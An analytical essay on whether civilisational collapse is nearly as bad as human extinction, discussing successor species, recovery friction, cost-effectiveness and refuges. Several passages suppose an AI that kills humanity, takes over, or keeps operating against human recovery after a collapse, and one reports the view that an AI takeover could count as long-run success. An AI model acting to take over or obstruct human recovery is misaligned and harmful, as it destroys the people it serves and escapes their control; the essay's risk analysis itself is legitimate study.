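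Grilo made the case for a successor in his comment on Arepo's calculators. Humans evolved within 66 million years of the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. He doubled this to allow for an even chance that another such disaster would interrupt the process, which gives an average wait of 132 million years. If the wait follows an exponential distribution and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that no intelligent species evolves in time is

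e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%

Grilo concludes that human extinction would reduce the value of the future by only about 0.05%, unless AI caused it. On that estimate, extinction is so small a loss that it is hardly usable as a unit for measuring other losses. A collapse that humanity survived, but that reduced the value of its future by 1%, would be about 20 times as bad as extinction.

Arepo doubts that there is a billion years to spare, the figure that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* also gives for the Earth as a whole. Arepo expects intelligent life to have only 100 to 500 million years, because the climate will become hostile long before the oceans evaporate. The chance of failure in Grilo's formula rises to 2% with 500 million years and to 47% with 100 million. Ord told Big Think that complex life probably has about 500 million years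 left, and that evolving intelligence again is "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

Arepo also suggests that human intelligence may have been an accident. On one theory, it developed through sexual selection, as a peacock's tail did, and abstract reasoning barely helped hunter-gatherers survive. Grilo replies that there is little evidence to decide between such theories, so he prefers to use how long the change took.

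Survivorship bias weakens the evidence from how long intelligence took to evolve, because only an intelligent species can ask the question. Even if the average wait were a trillion years, any planet that produced intelligence would have done so while it was habitable. Given that intelligence appeared at some point between 66 million years ago and 500 million years from now, it is only 2.6 times as likely to have appeared about now under Grilo's average wait of 132 million years as under the trillion-year wait. Someone who began by thinking the two waits equally plausible would end up 73% confident in the shorter one. They should then expect a 29% chance that no successor would evolve, rather than the 2% implied by the shorter wait alone.

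Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, make this correction for evolution as a whole. They model the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence as chance events that had to happen in that order. Before considering the fossil record, they treat every order of magnitude for each event's average wait as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. After considering it, they assign over 99% of the probability to combinations of average waits that would give a planet like the Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence.

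Much of this result depends on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years, as the paper acknowledges. The fossil record cannot distinguish a very long average wait from an even longer one, so allowing more very long waits in the starting assumptions leaves more of them in the conclusion. The result also assumes that our own existence is no evidence that intelligence is common. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, holds that people should think it more likely that they live in a universe with many observers, which excludes the slowest rates. The paper expresses reluctance to adopt this principle because it would also imply that the universe is almost certainly enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers found.

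More importantly, human extinction would not undo most of these steps. Complex cells, sex and vertebrates would probably still exist, so only the last step, the evolution of intelligence, would have to happen again. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues run one test closer to this situation. They assume that land vertebrates could evolve only after oxygen became plentiful, about 800 million years ago, and intelligence only after land vertebrates appeared, about 340 million years ago. Short waits then become much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability is still on rates at which intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Even this test includes the evolution of land vertebrates, which would probably not need repeating.

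The opposite view is that intelligence appeared late because the Earth was not ready for it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that an evolutionary step may have happened only once for reasons other than improbability. Other species may have taken it and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first to take it may have filled the available niche and kept out later ones. Crows and octopuses use tools, and humans may have driven Neanderthals to extinction, although researchers dispute this. If humans are keeping other species out, human extinction would give those species an opening. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the older view.

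*Children of time* gives another reason to expect another intelligent species to evolve after human extinction. The evolutionary preconditions for human-like intelligence, such as complex brains and socially learned behaviour, all appeared within the last 102 million years. The paper attributes this to life diversifying at an accelerating rate, which produced a growing range of mental abilities. Those preconditions would still be in place after a catastrophe that spared the animals that have them. An engineered virus that killed only humans would leave the other apes alive, while an asteroid might kill nearly every large mammal.

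Even an intelligent successor might fail. Arepo points out that it could go through collapses of its own. It might lack enough accessible fossil fuel to build a technological civilisation, a question also raised in *Not all x-risk is the same*. New coal and oil could form over such a long time, but Arepo notes that new uranium would not, and phosphate on the ocean floor might never become worth mining.

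If a successor has an even chance of evolving and would then have half of humanity's prospects, y is 0.25. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a friction of 4, this would raise the cost of a collapse relative to extinction from 0.39 to 0.52. The evidence does not support a y anywhere near Grilo's 0.9995, which would require almost every doubt about time, intelligence and resources to be mistaken.

### AI successors

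Grilo leaves AI out of his calculation because an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation itself. It might also prevent any other species from doing so. The loss would then depend on whether the AI's future had any value.

A contributor to *Thought experiment if human extinction improves the world* compares how two kinds of utilitarian would judge a future of moderately happy humans against one of very happy AIs. A hedonic utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, has no good reason to prefer the human future, but a utilitarian who counts only the preferences of people who exist, or will exist anyway, can consistently prefer it. The first conclusion requires AIs to be capable of happiness, because a hedonic utilitarian would value a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing no more than an empty one.

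Grilo thinks extinction through AI would be bad if it happened in the next few years, because nobody would have had time to plan a good transition. He does not think it would obviously be bad in a future already run by sentient and benevolent AIs. Arepo has some sympathy with this view. Users of the calculators can decide which kinds of beings matter, so someone who thinks AI successors would be as good as human ones can count an AI takeover as long-run success.

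Counting the value of an AI civilisation changes the cost of extinction only when AI is the cause. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth half as much as humanity's present prospects, and that no other species would evolve. Extinction through a pandemic would still cost 1, but extinction through AI would cost 0.5, not much more than a collapse that costs 0.39.

### The values of a rebuilt society

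*Fruit picking as an existential risk* leaves out the quality of future lives, but Arepo expects those lives to be worse after a catastrophe, which would raise the cost of a collapse. Let w be the value of success by a rebuilt civilisation, as a share of the value of success by today's. The table shows the cost of a collapse if the yearly risk is 0.1%, N is 120 years and the chance of recovery is 90%.

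| Friction | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Values matter most when friction is low, because a rebuilt civilisation would then probably succeed, and most of the long-run difference would come from what it did with its success. When friction is 16, a rebuilt civilisation would probably fail, so its values would make little difference.

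MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that moral progress depends heavily on chance. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without a particular campaign at a particular time. If he is right, survivors could regain modern technology without regaining modern moral views. The philosopher Nick Beckstead uses the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how well the future goes. In 2013 he argued that people who care about the distant future should try to bring about good trajectory changes as well as prevent existential catastrophes. A collapse that made later societies slightly crueller for millions of years would be a bad trajectory change.

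Whether w is above or below 1 depends partly on how today's values compare with those of a typical society. If today's values are unusually good, a society that rebuilt after a long gap would probably have worse ones, but if they are about average, there is no reason to expect a decline. Arepo makes a similar point about a successor species, which would be even less likely to share any good values that humans had acquired by luck. Grilo replies that, without further evidence, we should expect the values of a similarly capable species to be as good as ours.

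How long recovery takes also matters. Much of today's political culture might survive if the survivors lived in a few stable democracies and rebuilt within a century, but it probably would not survive a thousand years of scarcity and war. However, today's values include an acceptance of factory farming, and a rebuilt society might treat animals better. w seems more likely to be somewhat below 1 than above it, because most large societies in recorded history practised slavery and very few were democracies.

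### Denkenberger's direct estimates

David Denkenberger used to model recovery explicitly when he estimated the long-run cost of nuclear war. He then realised that a catastrophe could also do lasting harm by making global totalitarianism more likely or by leading people to build AI with worse values. A model of recovery leaves these effects out, so he began to estimate the loss of long-term value directly.

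Such an estimate can include disasters that never cause a collapse. A world war might leave one totalitarian power in control of everyone while factories and power stations kept running. A global tyranny would probably need modern communications and weapons, so after a full collapse it could arise only once society had largely recovered. A smaller catastrophe could therefore lead to tyranny sooner.

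Grilo reads figures that Denkenberger published in 2022 as implying that a 10% shortfall in global food production would reduce the value of the long-term future by 12%. Grilo, who equates such a shortfall with about 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, thinks the long-term effect would be negligible.

The 12% is slightly more than the loss from a complete collapse, which is equivalent to 0.11 extinctions when the yearly risk is 0.1% and friction is 1.4. If the shortfall caused harm only through tyranny or badly designed AI, and those futures were worth nothing, it would have to ruin about one in eight of the futures that would otherwise have gone well. That seems high for an event that would leave industry intact. The figure is also not broken down by cause, so critics will struggle to find the step they disagree with. Still, a model of recovery counts this kind of political damage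 as zero, which is almost certainly too low.

### The cost of delay

The formula for a collapse also leaves out any loss from delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling the nearby universe loses the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. But he concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of over ten million years, because the stars will last for billions of years.

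At that rate, each year of delay loses at most about one billionth of the value that extinction would. If a collapse delayed success by 4,000 years, the loss would be no more than 0.0004% of the loss from extinction. Even a delay of 33,000 years, the longest recovery in Rodriguez's pessimistic case, would lose only about 0.003% as much as extinction.

Delay matters more for a successor species. A wait of 132 million years could reduce the attainable value by up to 13%, which lowers y slightly. One reason for such a loss, which Arepo mentions, is that the universe is expanding, so a civilisation that starts later can reach less of it.

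Delay matters much more to anyone who values the future less simply because it is further away. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, success that arrives 1,000 years late is worth 37% as much. Even if the collapse left the chance of success unchanged, it would then be 63% as bad as extinction.

### Costs above 1 and below 0

A catastrophe is worse than extinction if it leaves humanity with prospects of negative expected value. Suppose humanity's present prospects have a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. Suppose also that a war creates a 30% chance that a cruel regime will spread to other stars, an outcome with a value of −4. If humanity's prospects are otherwise unchanged, their expected value after the war is 0.7 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.5. The loss is therefore 1.5, or 1.5 times the loss from extinction.

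People may disagree about which futures are worse than extinction. A commenter on *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”?* imagines that a third of humanity cares most about liberty, a third about earning rewards and a third about pure pleasure. A universe that maximised any one of these could seem much worse than extinction to the other two thirds.

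A collapse can have a negative cost. In the table of values above, the cost is −0.06 when friction is 1.4 and success by a rebuilt civilisation is worth 20% more than success by today's. The collapse lowers the chance of success by about 11%, but the better values more than make up for this. The collapse would still kill a great many people, and the −0.06 does not include those deaths. Arepo adds that an event which more than doubled the value of the future would have a cost below −1.

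The unit is hardest to interpret when humanity's present prospects are negative. Michael Dickens commented that an interstellar future could be much worse than an Earth-bound one if humans spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets. Arepo finds it hard to imagine settlers taking anything like wild animals with them, but worries about planets covered in factory farms. Human extinction would not end animal suffering on Earth either. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains* considers pandemics and nuclear war among the most likely ways for humans to disappear while wild animals survive.

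If an interstellar future would be bad overall, extinction would count as a benefit because it would prevent that future. A collapse that made such a future 39% less likely would still score 0.39 relative to extinction, because the values of both change sign. But the 0.39 would then measure a benefit, so the number means little without a judgement about whether humanity's future is likely to be good.

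## What the comparison implies for priorities

### The decision rule

Someone choosing between projects can use the cost of a collapse in units of extinction, C, as an exchange rate. Suppose that one project would lower the probability of collapse by Δc, and that another project with the same price would lower the probability of extinction by Δe. The project against collapse does more long-run good if

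C × Δc > Δe, or equivalently Δc > Δe ÷ C

If C is 0.20, money does more good preventing collapse than preventing extinction only if it would reduce the probability of collapse by more than five times as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction. The table gives this threshold for five of the cases calculated earlier, all with a 120-year time of perils and a 90% chance of recovery.

| Annual collapse risk | Friction | C | Threshold (1/C) |
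|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.3% | 1.4 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 0.3% | 4 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 0.86 | 1.2 |

Many projects lower both probabilities, and their value is Δe + C × Δc. Better detection of new diseases, for example, might stop a pandemic that would have killed everyone or one that would have left a few million survivors.

C measures only how bad a collapse would be, so a high C is not enough to make preventing collapse the better use of money. Tractability (how much difference effort makes) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing) matter just as much. Suppose C is 0.86, and a billion dollars of diplomacy would lower the probability of collapse by 1 in 100,000. If a billion dollars of research would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 20,000, the research does nearly six times as much good. But if so many people already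 do such research that another billion would lower that probability by only 1 in a million, the diplomacy is slightly better even when C is 0.11. Michael Dickens, who criticised the apple-tree parable, argues that people who are 90% sure that one cause matters more than another often neglect the second so badly that an extra dollar does more good there.

The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse is 0.3% and today's civilisation needs another 40 years to reach security. Cutting the risk to 0.2% for one year has a 0.1% chance of preventing a collapse. Keeping it at 0.2% for all 40 years raises the chance of getting through from 89% to 92%, which is about 36 times the benefit of the one-year cut. With C at 0.76, the lasting cut is worth about as much as removing a 3% chance of extinction. However, if the lower risk depends on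 paying inspectors every year, a fair comparison has to include 40 years of their salaries.

### Whether preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective

Nobody has good estimates of how much an extra dollar would reduce each risk. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, get around this by imagining governments that care mainly about people alive today and divide a fixed budget among risks to save as many of those people as possible. These governments would move money between risks until the last dollar spent on each saved the same expected number of lives. Extinction would kill twice as many people as a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, so under this allocation an extra dollar would reduce the probability of the smaller catastrophe by twice as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction.

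A donor who cares about the long run can then compare risks without knowing anything else about tractability, using what the paper calls the long-term value ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Let C be the long-run loss from a collapse as a share of the loss from extinction. The cost-effectiveness of preventing a collapse can be compared using the ratio of C to the share of people killed, which is 1 for extinction. The ratio divides by deaths because governments concerned about deaths would already have worked hard to prevent the deadliest collapses. If a collapse killed 90% of people and C were 0.39, the ratio would be 0.43, so preventing extinction would be more than twice as cost-effective. If C were 0.86, the ratio would be 0.96. On this reckoning, preventing a collapse is more cost-effective than preventing extinction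 only if C is larger than the share of people killed.

Alexandrie and Eden study population size rather than technology. They test the assumption behind Parfit's comparison, that the population would return to its old path after a catastrophe, against three models of how many children people have.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, survivors have more land each, so they grow richer and have more children until the population recovers. In a model based on social norms, families aim for a customary size whatever their income. A population that halves then remains half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1 for catastrophes of every size.

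In the Barro–Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, wages rise when workers are scarce. Higher incomes make children more affordable, but people also lose more pay when they take time off to raise them, which discourages having children. With standard values for the model's inputs, Alexandrie and Eden find that a shock killing more than about 13% of people would eventually reduce the population by an even larger share. Preventing such a shock could therefore be more cost-effective than preventing extinction, although they warn against relying on the exact figures.

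These results assume a catastrophe that kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact. In a later summary, Alexandrie contrasts this with a shock that destroys people and everything they use in production in equal proportion. If a war killed half the population and destroyed half the machinery and farmland, each survivor would have as much to work with as before. Wages would not change, and in all three models people would have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population would stay 50% smaller, giving a ratio of 1.

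Alexandrie and Eden illustrate the possible scale of such effects with mosquito nets. Saving a life with nets costs about $5,000. Giving the survivor an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000, so $100 buys 0.0022 of a life together with its capital. If the population stays larger in proportion for ever, and the future would otherwise contain 10²⁴ people, the long-run gain is

0.0022 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives

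That is about a thousand times the gain that philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated for spending $100 on biosecurity. The paper uses the example to show that measures other than preventing extinction could also have enormous long-run effects. It does not recommend the scheme, and it says the fertility model may not hold indefinitely.

A lasting proportional effect is hard to believe for a future large enough to contain 10²⁴ people. A civilisation spread across many stars would probably grow until energy or materials limited it, whatever its population had been in the twenty-first century. This is the Malthusian case, in which the population rebounds. The paper acknowledges that Malthusian conditions could return if families with many children came to predominate, or if AI-driven growth ran into limits on energy or land.

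Spending is also harder to divide between risks in practice. A forum post about the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, objects that money for pandemic preparedness lowers the risk of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level pandemics all at once, so nobody can buy protection against only the catastrophic ones. The post concludes that this narrows the differences between causes without showing which is best. The low level of spending on all these risks also suggests that governments have not balanced their spending in the way the model requires.

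A slow rebound could still make a collapse more damaging. Alexandrie and Eden note that population may affect the rate of technological progress, but leave this out of their model. If a successor civilisation had a tenth as many people, it would have far fewer inventors and engineers, which could increase its friction even if resources were plentiful.

### How urgent it is to prevent collapse

Arepo concludes that people concerned with the long-run future should work on preventing non-extinction catastrophes "almost as urgently" as on preventing extinction, and perhaps more urgently if those catastrophes are more likely. He calls this the strongest and "surely least controversial" consequence of his model. Dickens replied that the conclusion depends on the numbers, because measuring a catastrophe in units of extinction does not show that the value is close to 1, and he suspects that it is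 not.

Dickens is right that a single collapse would be much less bad than extinction. At a yearly collapse risk of 0.1%, the more plausible values of friction give a C of 0.11 to 0.39. But Arepo also makes a good point about likelihood. A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to nearly 10% over a century, and multiplying that by C gives an expected loss equal to that from a 1% to 4% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

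For nuclear war, collapse probably accounts for more of the long-run harm than direct extinction. Toby Ord's working assumption was that collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction. If C, the long-run harm of a collapse as a fraction of the harm of extinction, is 0.11, the two contribute about equally. If C is 0.39, collapse contributes almost four times as much.

Arepo made a rough estimate for the near future in reply to Dickens. It assumed a yearly risk of non-extinction catastrophe of 1% to 2% and gave a total of 20% to 35% over the next 10 to 20 years. The correct range is wider:

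- 1% a year for 10 years: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
- 2% a year for 20 years: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Arepo then supposed that a collapse would reduce the chance of long-run success by at least 10%. On the corrected figures, the expected loss equals that from a 1% to 3% chance of extinction, which is similar to or a little above Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, spread evenly over the century. But 1% to 2% a year is closer to an estimate of the risk of a nuclear war starting than of the risk of collapse. If the risk of collapse is 0.1% a year, it comes to 1% to 2% over 10 to 20 years. Even with a C of 0.39, that is only as bad as a 0.4% to 0.8% chance of extinction.

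Vasco Grilo doubts that such calculations are necessary. He thinks the number of lives saved would still be a good enough measure of work on collapse, perhaps with each life weighted by one divided by population size. Without the weights, a collapse that kills 90% of people counts as 0.9 extinctions, which makes it look even more urgent than Arepo's model usually does.

The weights change this considerably. Reducing a population of 8 billion to N people is then a total loss of ln(8 billion ÷ N), and reducing it to a single person is a loss of 22.8. On this scale, killing half of humanity is as bad as 0.03 extinctions, killing 90% is as bad as 0.10, and killing 99.99% is as bad as 0.40. The last two figures happen to be very close to the values of C for low and moderate friction.

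Grilo's weighted measure may therefore be a reasonable shortcut for comparing catastrophes that differ mainly in how many people they kill. It fails when they differ in other ways. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would score the same as a war that killed as many people but also ended industry everywhere. The measure also assigns no value to preserving books, soil or phosphorus for later civilisations, since doing so saves no one today.

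*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives a more basic reason to prefer ordinary measures. It argues that the measurable effects of interventions, such as those in global health, fade to nothing over time, and that the effects of efforts to prevent extinction probably would too. This is plausible for most interventions, because other people and later events gradually cancel their effects, but less plausible for extinction, because no one would be left to make up the loss. Collapse is an intermediate case. Its effects would fade if the survivors regained both today's technology and today's prospects, but Arepo disputes that they would.

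### If AI settles the matter first

The argument for preventing collapse takes for granted that civilisation will face much the same dangers for decades. Arepo accepts that AI would make the essay irrelevant to anyone who believes three things:

1. AI that matches or exceeds human abilities will arrive in not much more than a decade.
2. If it goes wrong, it will cause extinction.
3. If it goes well, it will solve humanity's other problems.

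On these assumptions, only a collapse in the next few years could affect the outcome, and AI would determine everything else. Treating the arrival of AI as the start of security lets us test shorter timelines in the formula. The following results are for a yearly risk of 0.1% and a friction of 4.

| Years until security | Risk of collapse before then | C | Expected loss, as a chance of extinction |
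|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 33 | 3.2% | 0.37 | 1.2% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.39 | 1.5% |

C falls slightly because a successor civilisation could also reach security sooner by building AI.

Forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ widely. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, machine learning researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. That definition is demanding, and the survey is old. Shulman and Thornley remark that AI has recently progressed faster than almost anyone expected.

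Arepo replies that other risks could still cause a greater expected loss if AI is much more than a decade away and the higher estimates of those risks are plausible. The 2032 forecast weakens this reply, but it still applies to anyone who accepts the 2059 forecast.

AI that goes wrong might also cause a collapse without causing extinction, in which case preparing for collapse would be worthwhile even if AI arrived soon. But stores of food and technical manuals would be of little use if the AI kept operating and opposed human recovery, so the case for preparing depends on the AI failing or leaving survivors alone afterwards.

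Arepo's reply about AI that goes well is more persuasive. Safe AI might only speed up ordinary life, while nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens remain. Arepo also asks whether humanity has to make AI safe only once, or again with every more powerful system. If it has to do so repeatedly, the first safe system would not end the time of perils.

Someone who rejects any of the three beliefs still has a reason to work on preventing collapse. Someone who is 80% confident that all three are true should still give that work at least a fifth of the value it would have without AI. But with a C of 0.39, reducing the value to a fifth raises the threshold for preferring work on collapse from 2.6 to about 13, even before allowing for the greater urgency of making AI safe.

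### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments do not need an estimate of C to justify spending much more on nuclear and pandemic risks. Shulman and Thornley show this with the method that American agencies use to assess road safety. They propose a ten-year package that would cost less than $400 billion. Nearly all of it would go to preventing pandemics, through better protective equipment, vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, and monitoring sewage and waterways for new pathogens. Reducing the risks from nuclear weapons and from AI would cost up to about $10 billion each. The nuclear measures include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

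They assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They then calculate its value to Americans in four steps:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
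3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the Department of Transportation, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, and about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

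The size of the risk reduction is the weakest step, because even the 0.1-point figure is defended mainly as a low bar. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger, since it does not depend on forecasting unprecedented events. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and judging by the past century, a pandemic that severe has about a 1% chance of occurring each year. Lowering that chance to 0.8% would justify spending up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

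Shulman and Thornley argue that people who care about the long run should ask governments to do only what this kind of analysis supports, because voters would reject a policy that sacrificed their own interests for tiny reductions in extinction risk. They also expect further spending to achieve little, because the best measures would already be funded and each one reduces the risk that the next could remove. Suppose a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other would lower it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

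Their comparison treats nuclear war as a lower priority for the long run than for people alive today. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the existential risk from one at only 0.1%. The cost of a recoverable collapse narrows this gap. Ord's figures imply a 0.05% chance of direct extinction and a 0.5% chance of collapse. If C is 0.39, the combined loss is

0.05% + (0.39 × 0.5%) ≈ 0.25%

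This is two and a half times the 0.1% existential risk in Ord's table. If half of full-scale nuclear wars caused a collapse instead of one in ten, the loss would be about 1%. But if C is only 0.11 and one war in ten causes a collapse, the loss is almost exactly 0.1%. The argument about friction therefore gives people focused on the long run a reason to take nuclear war more seriously, provided that friction is at least moderate.

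### Food, refuges and resources for successors

Societies can lower the risk of collapse by preparing to withstand a nuclear war as well as by preventing one. If the chance of a nuclear war is 0.3% a year and 30% of such wars would cause a collapse, nuclear war adds 0.09 percentage points to the yearly risk of collapse. Food that can be produced with little sunlight might reduce the 30% to 20%, which would lower the risk of collapse by as much as preventing a third of nuclear wars.

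Emergency food would also save people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support it. Shulman expects emergency measures to prevent more starvation than Luisa Rodriguez does. But he still expects a US-Russia war to kill billions of people on average, so there would be much to gain from better preparation. Food would do less to prevent a collapse caused by the failure of electricity, transport or government.

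Refuges are large, well-stocked shelters in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Shulman and Thornley call them a "pure longtermist good" because refuges would save almost none of the people alive today. But they would still let governments fund refuges if voters wanted them for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

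Refuges are less valuable when friction is high. If refuges raise the chance of recovery from 90% to 92%, and the yearly risk is 0.1%, the cost of a collapse falls by about 0.02 extinctions with a friction of 1.4. With a friction of 16 it falls by only 0.003, because a civilisation that recovered would probably fail later anyway. Similarly, a refuge that saves humanity from extinction reduces the loss from 1 to C, which is a large improvement if C is 0.11 but a small one if C is 0.86. C would be higher than usual in this case, because a few hundred survivors would have a worse chance of recovering than millions. The more convincing one finds Arepo's fears about later civilisations, the less one should expect from refuges alone.

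High friction instead favours leaving successors more to work with. Arepo suggests keeping carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere in ways that would survive a collapse, and recovering the nutrients in sewage rather than pumping them into the sea. If measures like these reduced friction from 4 to 3.5 at a yearly risk of 0.1%, C would fall from 0.39 to about 0.33. There is a 4% chance of a collapse in the next 40 years, so the expected gain equals that of removing a 0.2% chance of extinction. Cutting the risk of collapse by about a seventh would do as much good.

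Reducing friction by that much would probably be very expensive, because it would require improving a successor's access to most of the important resources at once. The most attractive measures also help people now. A coalition of countries that agreed to replace fossil fuels could justify the cost by the climate damage avoided, and it would also leave more coal in the ground. Recycling phosphorus near farms might pay for part of its cost. Storing practical manuals in dry places would be cheap, though they would need copying or replacing if recovery took many centuries.

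Arepo also argues that an early death wastes the resources society has used to raise and educate someone, which would give global health work an additional long-run benefit. But people who live longer also consume more, so the net effect on resources could be positive or negative. The direct reasons for preventing early deaths are much stronger than this one.

### Faster progress

A civilisation can improve its odds by reaching security sooner as well as by lowering its yearly risk. With a yearly risk of r, its chance of avoiding collapse over the remaining M years is approximately e^(−rM), which depends only on the product of r and M. If doubling the speed of progress halved the time remaining, civilisation would be safer unless the yearly risk at least doubled. Arepo concludes that faster technological progress is desirable, other things being equal, and perhaps even if it raises the yearly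 risk. Arepo adds that a shorter time of perils would use up fewer resources, so any successor would face less friction.

When the risk of collapse is moderate, faster progress brings only a small gain. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% and security is 40 years away. Making progress 10% faster would bring security nearly four years sooner and raise the chance of avoiding collapse from 96.1% to 96.4%. With a friction of 4, this is worth about as much as removing a 0.14% chance of extinction. If faster progress also raised the risk of extinction by more than 0.14 percentage points, for instance by leaving less time to make AI safe, it would do more harm than good.

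Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general case for faster progress. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to the same yearly risk for ever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. They hope that people will spend more on safety as they become richer.

Whether that is enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and under ideal policy the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and if it is below 1, faster growth can bring the catastrophe sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their main example, in line with much of the economic evidence.

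*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same measure in a model in which advanced AI speeds up growth but also raises the risk of extinction. When this measure is above 1, a planner accepts very little extra risk, however fast the economy would grow. When it is 1 or less, the planner accepts much more. The condition that makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner hopeful about growth is therefore also a reason not to take large risks for it. If people care so little about further luxuries that they will spend on safety instead, they should not risk extinction to get those luxuries sooner.

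Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that, in the simplest version of their argument, faster progress reduces the total risk only if the world is already on course to become safer. They also acknowledge that this version assumes everything affecting the risk speeds up equally. Speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well be safer than speeding up all research. In the newest version of their paper, they find that when growth is below the safest rate, faster growth would improve both prosperity and survival, but this is useful only to people who know whether the world is below that rate.

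Carl Shulman doubts that greater wealth would make the world safer. In a discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argues that countries can spend heavily on weapons and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. If they could resolve that fear and understood the risks, they could already combine high living standards with very little existential risk. On this view, agreements between rivals would reduce the danger much more reliably than growth.

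Other objections in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* concern AI. One commenter cites Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers more time. The commenter also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI gains more than safe AI from extra computing power and is easier for many teams to work on at once. Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn raises a different problem. If one ball would destroy civilisation, drawing faster brings it out sooner without changing the chance that it is there.

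These objections apply mainly to dangers from new inventions, while much of the risk of collapse comes from weapons that already exist. The case for faster development is therefore strongest for technologies that reduce existing dangers without creating new ones, such as vaccines, disease detection and clean energy. It is weakest for advanced AI, where a small increase in the risk of extinction could cancel the benefit of shortening the time of perils.
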